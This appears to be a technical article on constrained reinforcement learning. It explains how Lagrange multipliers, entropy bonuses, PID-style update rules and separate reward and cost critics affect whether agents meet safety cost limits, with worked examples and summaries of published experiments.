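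Szepesvári calls the belief that the optimal multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy", and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, including always playing rock. But the opponent could beat constant rock by switching to paper. The even mix is the only strategy the opponent can't exploit by switching. In the small example, the multiplier's update rule corresponds to the opponent. At λ = 2, the always-risky policy exceeds the limit, so the rule would raise λ. λ stays at 2 only under the 75% policy.

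How much this matters depends on the task. Szepesvári notes that with one limit, some best policy needs to randomise in at most one state. In a large task, the tie could therefore involve a single choice, which might be trivial or might decide whether the agent complies. Companies may prefer to avoid randomness altogether, since random decisions are hard to explain to customers. But checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

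### How entropy regularisation breaks the tie

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the equivalence does hold if the agent earns a suitable bonus for randomness and some policy can stay strictly within the limit. The solution to the constrained problem is always among the best policies at the optimal multiplier. The bonus, called entropy regularisation, leaves only one best policy for each multiplier, so the one at the optimal multiplier must be the solution. In the picture, the bonus bends the straight edge into a curve, which the line touches at only one point.

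In the small example with a temperature of τ = 1, solving the previous section's formula for λ gives

λ = 2 − ln(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.75 the odds are 3 to 1, and ln 3 is about 1.10, so λ is about 0.90. An agent trained with this fixed penalty and no limit would learn the right mix.

The bonus changes the agent's behaviour even when there is no penalty. Under a 90% limit, an agent without the bonus would take the risky action 90% of the time, but an agent with it does so only 88% of the time. A small bonus also makes the result very sensitive to λ. At τ = 0.1, the correct λ is 1.89. Setting it 0.1 too low raises the share of risky actions from 75% to 89%, and setting it 0.1 too high cuts the share to 52%. At τ = 1, the same errors give 77% and 73%. A designer who wants the bonus to have little effect on the agent's behaviour therefore has to know λ much more precisely, and usually can't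 know it before training.

### The multiplier as a price

The optimal multiplier λ* is the amount the agent would gain per unit of extra cost allowed, which economists call a shadow price. This follows from the bound g(λ). Let F(d) be the best total that a compliant policy can reach under the limit d, including any entropy bonus. At λ*, the bound equals F(d). Suppose the designer loosens the limit by a small amount δ and leaves the multiplier alone. The limit enters the bound only through the term λ*d, so the bound rises by λ*δ, and F can rise by at most that much. If the designer instead tightens the limit by δ, the bound falls by λ*δ, and F must fall by at least that much. The slope of F must therefore be λ* wherever F is smooth.

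In the small example, loosening the limit from 75% to 76% raises the average reward by 0.02 and lowers the entropy bonus by about 0.011. The net gain is about 0.009 for a 0.01 increase in the limit, or roughly 0.9 per unit, in line with the multiplier of 0.90. The multiplier measures the combined change in reward and entropy, so it is lower than the gain in reward alone, which is 2 per unit.

With the same reward, the same cost and τ = 1 throughout, the multiplier changes with the limit:

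| Limit on risky actions | Multiplier | Share of risky actions | Penalised reward for the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 88% | 2 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 0 |

The 90% limit is slack, so loosening it would gain nothing and its multiplier is 0. The 50% limit holds the agent far below the share of risky actions it would otherwise choose, so its multiplier is high. A risky action does the same harm in every row. The multiplier measures how tight the limit is, so it doesn't show that the agent with λ = 2 cares more about safety than the agent with λ = 0.90. The multiplier also depends on the reward for the risky action. If that reward were 4 instead of 2, the 75% limit would need a multiplier of 2.90.

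In this example, the price varies only because of the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, it would be 2 for any limit between 0% and 100%. In larger tasks the price usually varies anyway, because some ways of reducing cost sacrifice less reward than others. A delivery robot might avoid most collisions by slowing down at corners, which takes little extra time, and avoid the last few only by making long detours. As the limit gets tighter, the robot gives up more deliveries for each further collision it avoids.

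### Fixed and moving multipliers in simulated robots

In a paper first released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues measured how the trade-off between return and cost varies across their eight simulated robot tasks. They trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,000 runs. They then plotted average return against average cost.

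The slope of the resulting curve often varies within a single task. In Circle, one of the navigation tasks, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so a limit of 10 restricts the robot much more than a limit of 100. In Hopper, one of the speed-restricted tasks, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300.

The second steep stretch in Hopper probably reflects imperfect training, or the smoothing that the researchers applied to noisy results. A curve of the best achievable trade-offs could not flatten and then steepen, because a coin flip between a low-cost policy and a high-cost one would do better than the policies in between. The multipliers in this experiment also don't directly measure how much reward a unit of cost is worth, because the training code rescales the reward and cost signals to have equal influence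 at λ = 1.

The researchers then compared three ways of meeting a given limit. The first kept λ fixed at the value the earlier runs suggested for that limit. The second used the standard update rule. The third used a PID rule from control engineering, which also responds directly to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit. The table gives the average return in two of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

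| Task and cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Standard rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 (428.9) | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,713 (347.5) |

No method did best in every test. Among the methods that kept to the limit on average, the fixed multiplier earned the most reward in Circle at a limit of 10, the standard rule did in Hopper at 25, and the PID rule did in the other two rows. In Goal, another navigation task, all three methods exceeded a limit of 25. These rankings could easily change, because results differed a lot between seeds and the researchers tried only one setting of the PID rule.

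The fixed multiplier used less than a fifth of the allowed cost in Circle at a limit of 25, and exceeded the limit in Hopper at 400, where the cost had a standard deviation of 199 across seeds. Spoor and colleagues attribute the fixed multiplier's deviations from the curves to smoothing. Near-ties could also have contributed, because almost the same multiplier suits a wide range of costs along a nearly straight stretch of the curve. The agents trained without an entropy bonus, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result doesn't guarantee that a fixed multiplier would work.

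### Giving the agent a memory of its costs

If no fixed weight can produce the right mix, the agent can achieve it by switching between policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do this by including the multiplier, λ, in the state. The agent trains with many values of λ and learns the best policy for each. After training, the update rule keeps adjusting λ as the agent acts, and the agent follows the policy for the current value.

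In the small example, the trained agent takes the risky action when λ is below 2 and the safe action otherwise. Suppose λ = 2 and η = 0.1. The agent takes the safe action, which lowers λ by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, to 1.925. It then takes the risky action three times, raising λ by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 each time, until λ is back at 2 and the cycle repeats. The agent never randomises, and neither of the policies it switches between solves the problem alone, but over time its actions have exactly the required mix of one safe to three risky.

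The multiplier works here as a memory, rising when the agent has recently exceeded its allowance and falling when it has stayed under. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1. They also prove that the average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss its target. In the small example, B is 0.75, so the shortfall is at most about 0.03 per step.

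The guarantee holds only in the long run. If λ starts at 0, the agent takes the risky action 80 times in a row before λ reaches 2, which is 20 more than a 75% share would allow. It never makes up for those 20, although their share of the total shrinks as the run gets longer. A larger η shortens this phase but weakens the guarantee on reward. The agent also needs a working cost signal after training, since λ can't change without one.

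In a test of the method, an agent moving around a square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four separate regions. After training, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

Another option is to include the remaining budget in the state. Suppose the small example lasts 100 steps without discounting, and the agent may take the risky action up to 75 times. If the state includes the number of risky actions left, the designer can set the penalty to zero until that number runs out and to 3 for each risky action after that. The first 75 risky actions then earn 2 each and any others lose 1, so the best policies take exactly 75. One fixed reward is now enough because the agent can see how much of its budget it has used.

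Giving the agent a budget solves a stricter problem than the original one. The original limit applies to the expected cost, so an agent that takes the risky action with probability 0.75 complies even though its cost exceeds 75 in about 46% of runs, which never happens to the agent with a budget. The stricter rule doesn't reduce reward in this example, since both agents average 150, but it might in other tasks, because an agent with a budget can't offset a high-cost run with a low-cost one.

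### Can a single reward express a limit at all?

Szepesvári concludes from his example that Sutton's reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with limits. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) don't dispute the mathematics, but they attribute the problem to the limit rather than the hypothesis. They prove that a single reward can express someone's preferences between possible futures if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from standard utility theory, and the fifth governs preferences when an extra step is added at the start. Limits on expected cost can violate the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.

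The paper's example of a violation uses four short histories, but the small example also produces one. The designer prefers the 75% policy to the always-risky policy, which breaks the limit. If each is mixed equally with the always-safe policy, the mixture with the 75% policy takes the risky action 37.5% of the time and earns 0.75 per step, while the mixture with the always-risky policy takes it 50% of the time and earns 1. Both mixtures comply with the limit, so the designer now prefers the one with the always-risky policy.

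Someone who accepts independence as a test of rationality will see this reversal as a sign that the designer hasn't thought the goal through. They will object that the same harm shouldn't matter more because the agent is already near 75%. But some requirements do concern an average. A carmaker that has to meet an average emissions standard across its fleet can sell a few more polluting cars if the rest are clean, and it isn't confused to prefer doing so. The dispute depends on whether the designer's limit is a requirement in its own right or a rough stand-in for the harm that each risky action does. If it is a stand-in, a fixed penalty for that harm would be better than a limit.

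In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to have the right best policy, because agents in complex tasks rarely reach the best one. By this standard, a single reward can match a combination of several rewards only if the combination is a weighted sum. No single reward can therefore match a safety limit, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy already complies.

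In the small example, if the reward depends only on the state and the action, the average reward is a linear function of the probability of the risky action. A linear function can't rise until that probability reaches 75% and then fall, which rules out every such reward, including those that don't have the form r − λc.

The entropy bonus corrects which policy scores best, but other policies can still be ranked wrongly. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.90, the average total is highest when the agent takes the risky action 75% of the time, as it should be. But a policy that takes it 80% of the time scores 1.38, while one that takes it 50% of the time scores 1.24. If training stops early, the agent that breaks the limit would score higher than the one that complies. Skalse and Abate's stricter standard therefore seems right for designers who expect imperfect training, as nearly all do in practice.

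Some safety goals are stricter than a limit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. This preference violates a different axiom, continuity, which requires that a small enough chance of a bad outcome can be worth taking for a better reward. No finite penalty can express such a goal. For example, if the penalty for a crash is 1,000 and the reward for a shortcut is 2, the best policy takes the shortcut whenever the chance of a crash is below 0.2%.

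Shakerinava and colleagues show that this kind of goal needs a reward made of two numbers, which the agent compares in order. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe, and uses the ordinary reward only to choose between equally safe policies. They prove that the best policies for such rewards keep many convenient properties of single-reward tasks that the best policies under limits lose. But a strict priority can't replace a limit either. In the small example, an agent that put avoiding cost first would never take the risky action, even though the designer would accept it 75% of the time.

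## What happens to value estimates while the multiplier is moving?

The multiplier usually changes during training, and a pooled critic predicts a total that depends on it. Each change therefore makes the critic's predictions wrong, even if the environment and the policy stay the same.

### How far the target moves

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, train a pooled critic and split its target into two parts. For a fixed policy,

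V_λ(s) = V_r(s) − λV_c(s)

where V_r is the reward value and V_c the cost value. Neither part contains λ. If λ changes by Δλ, the pooled value therefore changes by −Δλ · V_c(s).

The coin-flipping agent's cost averages 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.9, it has V_r = 10 and V_c = 5. At λ = 1, an accurate pooled critic predicts 10 − 5 = 5. If training raises λ to 3, the correct value becomes 10 − 15 = −5, a drop of 10, even though the agent's behavior, rewards and costs haven't changed. If the critic closes 10% of the remaining gap with each update, about 35% of the gap is left after ten updates, so its prediction is still about 3.5 too high.

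A critic that bootstraps takes much longer, because its target includes its own outdated prediction. With temporal-difference learning, the first target after the change averages −0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4, which is only 1 below the old prediction. At a learning rate of 0.1, the critic moves by 0.1, or 1% of the gap, and it needs about 105 updates to get within 3.5 of the correct value. A higher discount factor both widens the gap and slows the rate at which the critic closes it. With γ = 0.99, V_c is 50, so the same change in λ moves the correct value by 100, and the critic closes only 0.1% of the gap per update.

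### Which errors cancel in the advantage

The policy learns from advantages, where an error that is the same for every action in a state cancels out. How much of an outdated critic's error cancels depends on what the critic predicts.

Suppose the critic predicts action values and, at λ = 1, has learned 5.5 for the coin-flipping agent's risky action and 4.5 for the safe one. At λ = 3 the correct values are −5.5 and −4.5, so the old predictions are too high by 11 and 9. An equal error in both would leave the ranking unchanged, but the risky action is overestimated by 2 more, so the critic still puts it ahead by 1 when it is now worse by 1. If each update closes 10% of the remaining gap between each prediction and its correct value, the risky action stays ahead for six updates and falls behind on the seventh.

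Other critics predict only state values, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of an action as

r − λc + γV(s′) − V(s)

using the current λ for the cost it has just seen. With the outdated prediction of 5, this gives −1.5 for the risky action and −0.5 for the safe one. The correct advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. Both estimates are too low by 1, so the ranking is right. The shared error doesn't bias the policy's average update, but it does make individual updates noisier.

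This works only because both actions lead back to the same state. The formula applies the current λ to the immediate cost, but all the later costs inside V(s′) are still weighted by the old λ. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction where the crowded hall leads to a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and the empty hall leads to a reward of 2 and no cost. Without discounting, the empty hall has a value of 2 at any λ, while the crowded hall has a value of 3 at λ = 1 and −1 at λ = 3. Stepping into either hall has no immediate cost, so if λ rises from 1 to 3, the estimates at the junction still favour the crowded hall until the critic adjusts to the new λ.

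In general, the error in this one-step estimate is Δλ[γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)]. The V_c(s) term is the same for every action in s, so it cancels in comparisons between actions, but the V_c(s′) term remains. After a rise in λ, the remaining term favours actions that lead to more future cost, and after a fall it makes the agent too cautious.

The error has the form of a potential-based term with Φ = Δλ · V_c, so its intermediate terms cancel when it is summed over several steps. If the algorithm replaces the one-step estimate with the full return, recomputed at the current λ, only −Δλ · V_c(s) remains. This term is the same for every action in s, so it doesn't affect how the actions compare. Using real rewards over more steps therefore reduces the bias from an outdated critic, but full returns are noisier.

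### Moving the multiplier slowly

Tessler and colleagues change the multiplier λ slowly enough for the critic's value estimates to keep up. The critic's step size is the largest, the policy's is smaller, and the multiplier's is the smallest. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) points out that ordinary actor-critic training already has two timescales and that a learned multiplier adds a third.

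The convergence proof requires step sizes that shrink during training. Their sum must be infinite, so that training can't stall early, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that noise dies out. Each slower step size must also become negligible compared with the next faster one. For example, the step sizes at update k could be k^−0.55 for the critic, k^−0.75 for the policy and k^−1 for the multiplier. After 10,000 updates, these are about 0.006, 0.001 and 0.0001.

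The ratio matters because a critic lags behind a steadily moving target. If λ rises by δ per update and the critic closes a fraction κ of the gap each time, the error settles at about δV_c/κ, which shrinks to zero as δ/κ does. For the coin-flipping agent with δ = 0.01, the error is about 0.5 if κ is 10% and about 5 if κ is 1%.

Tessler and colleagues prove that training then converges, with probability 1, to a policy that meets the limit. They assume that any policy where training could get stuck while reducing the discounted cost also meets the limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final policy earns the highest reward. They update λ from measured costs, so errors in the critic affect the multiplier only through the policy.

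The experiments used six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25% of the maximum. Final torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, and three robots ended slightly above the limit. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs forward, a fixed penalty of 0.1 cut torque to 13.9%, but the reward was about zero. A fixed penalty of 0.00001 gave a reward of 2,462 at 40.8% torque. The moving multiplier gave a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque. A pooled critic can therefore work in practice, at least when the multiplier moves slowly.

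But with a slow multiplier, the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect, as *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out. In the small example, an always-risky agent exceeds the limit by 0.25. With η = 0.001, λ rises by 0.00025 per update and takes 8,000 updates to get from 0 to 2. The right λ can also change as the agent gets better at earning reward, and a slow multiplier falls behind.

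Designers also often use constant learning rates, which the proof doesn't cover. In one environment, *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) used a learning rate of 0.03 for the multipliers and 0.0003 for the policy and critics, although it updated the multipliers a tenth as often. The rates apply to different quantities, so their ratio doesn't measure relative speed, but these settings don't guarantee that the multiplier changes most slowly.

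*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) keeps the pooled critic, starts the multipliers at zero, updates them more slowly than the policy, and only lets them rise. This stops the agent from swinging between safe and unsafe policies, but it also makes any overshoot permanent. In the small example, if λ reached 2.1, it could not come back down, and the safe action would remain the best one.

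### Keeping reward and cost apart

With separate critics, λ has no direct effect on the value estimates, because neither V_r nor V_c contains it. When λ goes from 1 to 3, the agent immediately computes the new combined value, 10 − 3 × 5 = −5. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics because λ may change rapidly under their method. Roy and colleagues train one critic for the reward and one for each behavioural requirement, so that adjusting the multipliers doesn't change the scale of what any critic must predict.

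The drawback is that the agent multiplies any error in the cost critic by λ, so the critic's accuracy (the subject of the next section) matters more when λ is large.

Stored data needs the same separation. If an algorithm reuses past transitions and stores only their penalised reward, each entry reflects the λ in use when the agent recorded it. Suppose half the entries date from λ = 1, when the risky action earned a reward of 1, and half from λ = 3, when it earned −1. Its average reward is then 0, so the critic learns that the two actions have equal value, which is correct for λ = 2 but not for the current λ of 3.

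Roy and colleagues avoid this by storing the reward and an indicator for each requirement as separate numbers. A designer with a pooled critic can do the same and recompute r − λc with the current λ whenever the algorithm draws an old transition. The critic's predictions still need time to adjust when λ changes, but the data no longer pulls them towards an old multiplier.

### Limiting the size of the weights

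A large λ also makes the policy updates large, however many critics there are. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, so reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ), cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ), and the two weights always add up to 1. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best at a given λ. The rescaling would also help a pooled critic. For the coin-flipping agent, the rescaled value goes from 2.5 at λ = 1 to −1.25 at λ = 3, a drop of 3.75 instead of 10.

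If the agent earns an entropy bonus, the designer has to divide the bonus too. Otherwise its influence grows as λ rises. With τ = 1 and an undivided bonus, the small example would reach its 75% limit at a multiplier of about 0.43 instead of 0.90, so the final multiplier would no longer be the shadow price.

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) used similar weights a year earlier, because actor-critic methods are sensitive to large swings in value. Its agents minimise a cost, such as energy use, while keeping reward above a set level, so the multiplier applies to the reward. An untrained agent starts far below that level, so the multiplier can grow very large before the agent learns the task.

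Roy and colleagues extended the idea to several requirements. To test it, they gave the agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, for the first 7.5 million training steps, then replaced it with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, λ kept climbing, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed, but training stayed stable when the weights added up to 1. The agent had separate critics in both cases. Roy and colleagues attribute the collapse to ever larger steps in the policy, which separate critics don't prevent.

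### The policy still moves

Changing λ is meant to change the policy, and a new policy has new values. If λ = 3 eventually turns the coin-flipping agent into an always-safe one, V_r falls from 10 to 0 and V_c falls from 5 to 0. Separate critics have to learn both changes. A pooled critic has to follow a less direct path, because its correct value first drops from 5 to −5 when λ changes and then rises to 0 as the policy changes.

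*Transient Non-stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar et al., 2020) lists three kinds of change that affect a critic even in a fixed environment. When the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and the true values of the states it visited before also change. A critic that bootstraps also has a moving target, even under a fixed policy. Using separate critics doesn't remove any of these changes. If λ oscillates, the policy does too, and the correct values for both critics change with it.

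### Why multipliers oscillate

Unless λ hits its floor of zero, the standard update rule sets it to its starting value plus η times the sum of every excess so far. Control engineers call this integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit. The penalty is then too strong, and the cost keeps falling. λ comes down only after the agent has spent some time below the limit, and it then tends to fall too far.

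A simple model of the small example shows the cycle. Each update changes the probability of the risky action by 0.01 × (2 − λ), and changes λ by 0.04 times the probability's excess over 75%. The probability starts at 95%, with λ = 2. About 79 updates later it is down to 75%, but λ has reached 2.4, so the probability keeps falling to 55% before it climbs back to 95%. The whole cycle takes about 314 updates. The probability averages exactly 75% over a cycle, but it is above that limit half the time.

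Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who showed that such a system behaves like a weight on a spring. The curvature of the objective acts as friction. In the small example, the penalised reward is linear in the probability of the risky action, so there is no friction and the swings don't die out. An entropy bonus would add friction because it makes the objective curved.

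The PID rule damps the swings by changing how the multiplier is set. Its proportional part adds K_P times the current excess cost to λ, so the penalty starts to ease as soon as the cost starts to fall. In the model above, K_P = 1 shrinks each swing to about a fifth of the one before. In Stooke and colleagues' version, the derivative part raises λ while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit, and does nothing while the cost is falling.

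They tested this on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. With the standard rule, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Adding the proportional part removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of step sizes. Raising the step size of the standard rule also reduced the cost swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots received less reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, warns that PID settings can also cause problems, such as when too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier itself oscillate.

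The accumulated part can also grow too large early in training. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that this happens when the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe, and replaces the running sum with a weighted average of recent violations. But this average falls to zero once the agent complies, and so does the multiplier. Under this rule alone, an agent that needs a penalty to stay within the limit therefore settles slightly above the limit. The standard rule's running sum avoids this because it can stay positive when the excess is zero.

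Other researchers have found less benefit from damping. In *Saute RL* (2022), the PID rule did not perform significantly differently from the standard one, even after extensive tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had safety costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without. Spoor and colleagues' results, described in the previous section, were also mixed. Damping works in theory, but its benefit seems to depend heavily on the task and the settings.

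### Three methods from 2026

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a tool control engineers use for systems that keep drifting. Their method replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually tightens, which avoids a large early excess that would drive λ too high. If the cost starts at 50 and is holding steady, and the limit is 25, one of their settings puts the target at about 43 after 10 units of time and 26 after 50. The method also estimates how far the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, and corrects for it.

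With a fixed target and fixed settings, the formula is a PID rule, so the new elements are the moving target and a way to set the gains automatically from observed costs. The researchers compared the three rules in two tasks over five random seeds. The table shows how often the agent broke the limit during training in one task, where a simulated racing car drives to a goal.

| Training algorithm | Standard rule | PID rule | ADRC |
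|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

In one task, ADRC helped PPO and TRPO, which learn from fresh data, much more than DDPG and TD3, which reuse old data. That pattern doesn't hold in the other task, in which a car pushes a box. There, ADRC cut TD3's violations from 81% to 41%. The PPO results also varied by about 20 percentage points between seeds. In a separate test with PPO, the full method broke the limit 33% of the time. It did so 65% of the time without the moving target and 54% without the automatic gain, so both parts seem to matter.

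Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the running sum and compute λ afresh from each batch of runs. The obvious way to do this fails. For a fixed policy with cost c, the multiplier minimises λ(d − c), which is a straight line in λ. The exact answer is therefore zero whenever the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value whenever it is above. Yu and colleagues smooth out this jump by choosing λ so that

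λ/β = c + m(λ) − d

where β sets the strength of the response and m(λ) is a second average of the cost, which gives more weight to runs with a high penalised return. If the right-hand side is negative even at λ = 0, the multiplier is zero.

If every run has the same cost c, the paper's settings of β = 0.1 and a limit of 25 give λ = 0.1 × (2c − 25). The penalty starts when the cost passes 12.5, half the limit, and reaches 2.5 at the limit. It doesn't depend on past costs, so it can fall without old violations having to be offset first.

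On Ant, where a four-legged robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, this method broke the cost limit in 6.7% of updates, compared with 38.7% for the standard rule. The rewards were almost the same, at 3,200 and 3,206. λ changed by an average of 0.087 per update, more than eleven times the standard rule's 0.0075. So with separate reward and cost critics, the multiplier doesn't have to move slowly to keep the agent within the cost limit in most updates.

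Starting the penalty early explains part of the improvement. A simpler variant used a fixed early penalty that matched the new method's starting point and slope when all runs cost the same, and it broke the limit in 24.8% of updates. Its multiplier moved about as much on average as the new method's, so the rest of the gain must come from how the new method adjusts to the current cost. The new method's rule ties each cost to a particular multiplier, so in theory it lands exactly on the limit only if β suits the task.

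Both of these methods use a single multiplier for every state. Keeping the agent safe in every state, not just on average, requires a multiplier for each state. In 2019, Bohez and colleagues trained a network to output these multipliers, assuming that similar states need similar ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why using a network makes oscillation worse. When the network raises the multiplier near a hazard, it can also raise it in safe states nearby. When the policy stops visiting a hazard, later updates can erase the penalty there, even though the hazard is as dangerous as before.

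Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which acts immediately while the multiplier catches up. It also changes how the network learns. The usual approach nudges the network's parameters in the direction that raises or lowers the multipliers, which can change them by the wrong amounts. ALaM instead computes a target for each state,

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

where F(s) is the predicted future cost and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty, and trains the network to match it.

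Across eight simulated robot tasks with five seeds each, ALaM balanced reward and cost best overall among the methods compared. A version that kept the squared penalty but updated the parameters in the usual way oscillated more. The researchers also made the multiplier change more slowly than the policy by updating its network once every 200 policy steps, with a tenth of the policy's learning rate. ALaM's convergence proof assumes that the network can match its targets exactly and that reward and cost are well-behaved functions of the policy, which neural networks don't guarantee.

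### Does a passing disturbance leave a lasting mark?

Even if λ settles and the critic catches up, the networks have spent part of their training on targets that no longer apply. Igl and colleagues tested whether this kind of early training has a lasting effect. They trained an image classifier for 2,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, and altered the training data only during the first 1,000. In one version, the network started with a small part of the data and gradually received the rest. In the other two, the labels started out wrong and were gradually corrected. Wrong labels stayed the same until corrected in one of these versions and changed every round in the other.

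By the end, all three networks classified the training images almost as well as an undisturbed one. They did clearly worse on new images, and 1,500 rounds of clean data didn't fix this. The wrong labels represented a critic's errors, so they are a fair analogy for the errors of a pooled critic after λ has moved. But the experiment involved no rewards, costs or multipliers.

Later researchers have mostly studied this as a loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to learn new things. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures plasticity as the fraction of the initial error that training can remove in a set number of steps. The critic that closes 10% of its gap per update removes about 88% of its squared error in ten updates. If it removed only half of its squared error in ten updates after a later change of the same size, it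 would have lost plasticity.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new targets from networks that fit them but do badly on new inputs, as in Igl and colleagues' experiment. One cause is that a network's parameters tend to grow during training, so each update changes them by a smaller proportion. Raising the effective learning rate can restore much of the lost ability.

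*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) traces plasticity loss in value-based reinforcement learning to a changing mix of data and a changing target. A moving multiplier causes both changes whether the agent uses a pooled critic or separate critics, but with separate critics it does so only by changing the policy.

None of these studies varied a safety multiplier. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) comes closest, because it reversed the rewards after each phase of learning. Its agent predicts how often it will encounter features of the environment and applies the reward weights afterwards, much as separate critics keep λ out of their predictions. When the same tasks returned, an agent that also protected its older learning found a good policy in fewer steps. But reversing a reward is a much more abrupt change than letting a multiplier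 drift from 1 to 3.

Roy and colleagues' impossible requirement drove a multiplier to extreme values, and the agent's performance collapsed. A multiplier that has climbed for 7.5 million steps takes time to come down, so the penalty may have stayed too high for the rest of training, and the collapse doesn't show lasting damage to the networks. A cleaner test would compare an agent trained at one λ from the start with an agent that reached the same λ after large swings. If both then trained for long enough at that λ, any remaining difference would come from their histories.

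Igl and colleagues' remedy would apply whatever the cause. They periodically train new networks to copy the current policy and value estimates, then continue with the copies. In six video games with separate training and test levels, this improved the average score on the test levels. In one game, *Climber*, the score improved on the test levels but not on the training levels, as one would expect if the old network had learned the training levels well but carried over poor internal features from earlier in training.

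## Are separate reward and cost estimates accurate once the agent acts on them?

Separate critics keep the multiplier out of the value estimates, but the agent still uses those estimates to choose its actions. An agent that favors actions with a low estimated cost tends to choose ones whose cost its critic has underestimated.

### How choosing an action biases its estimate

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a true cost value of 5. The critic's estimate for each is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability, so each estimate is right on average. The four equally likely pairs of estimates are 4 and 4, 4 and 6, 6 and 4, and 6 and 6. If the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 4 in three of the four cases and 6 in the other. The average is 4.5, which is 0.5 below the true value. With ten such actions the bias is almost 1, because at least one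 of the ten estimates is nearly always too low.

Bootstrapping spreads this bias to earlier states. Suppose an earlier state has no cost of its own and always leads to this choice, with γ = 0.9. Its correct cost value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but the critic's target averages 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The estimate is therefore 0.45 too low, even though the agent has no choice to make there. If every state offers two equally costly actions with new errors, and both lead to the same next state, each state adds 0.5 to the bias and inherits 90% of the next state's bias. The total approaches 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, or 50 if γ = 0.99.

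Whenever λ is above zero, training moves an actor-critic policy towards actions with a lower estimated cost. This has a similar effect to comparing a list of actions and taking the minimum, which actor-critic agents don't usually do. New data counteracts the resulting bias, because when the agent takes an action whose cost looks low, it observes the real cost and the critic can correct the estimate. The bias lasts only if new errors appear faster than new data removes them.

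### How reward errors make it worse

The same selection effect makes an agent overestimate reward, because it favours actions whose estimated reward is too high. Researchers have known about this bias for decades. A common remedy, used in TD3, is to train two reward critics and take the lower of their estimates.

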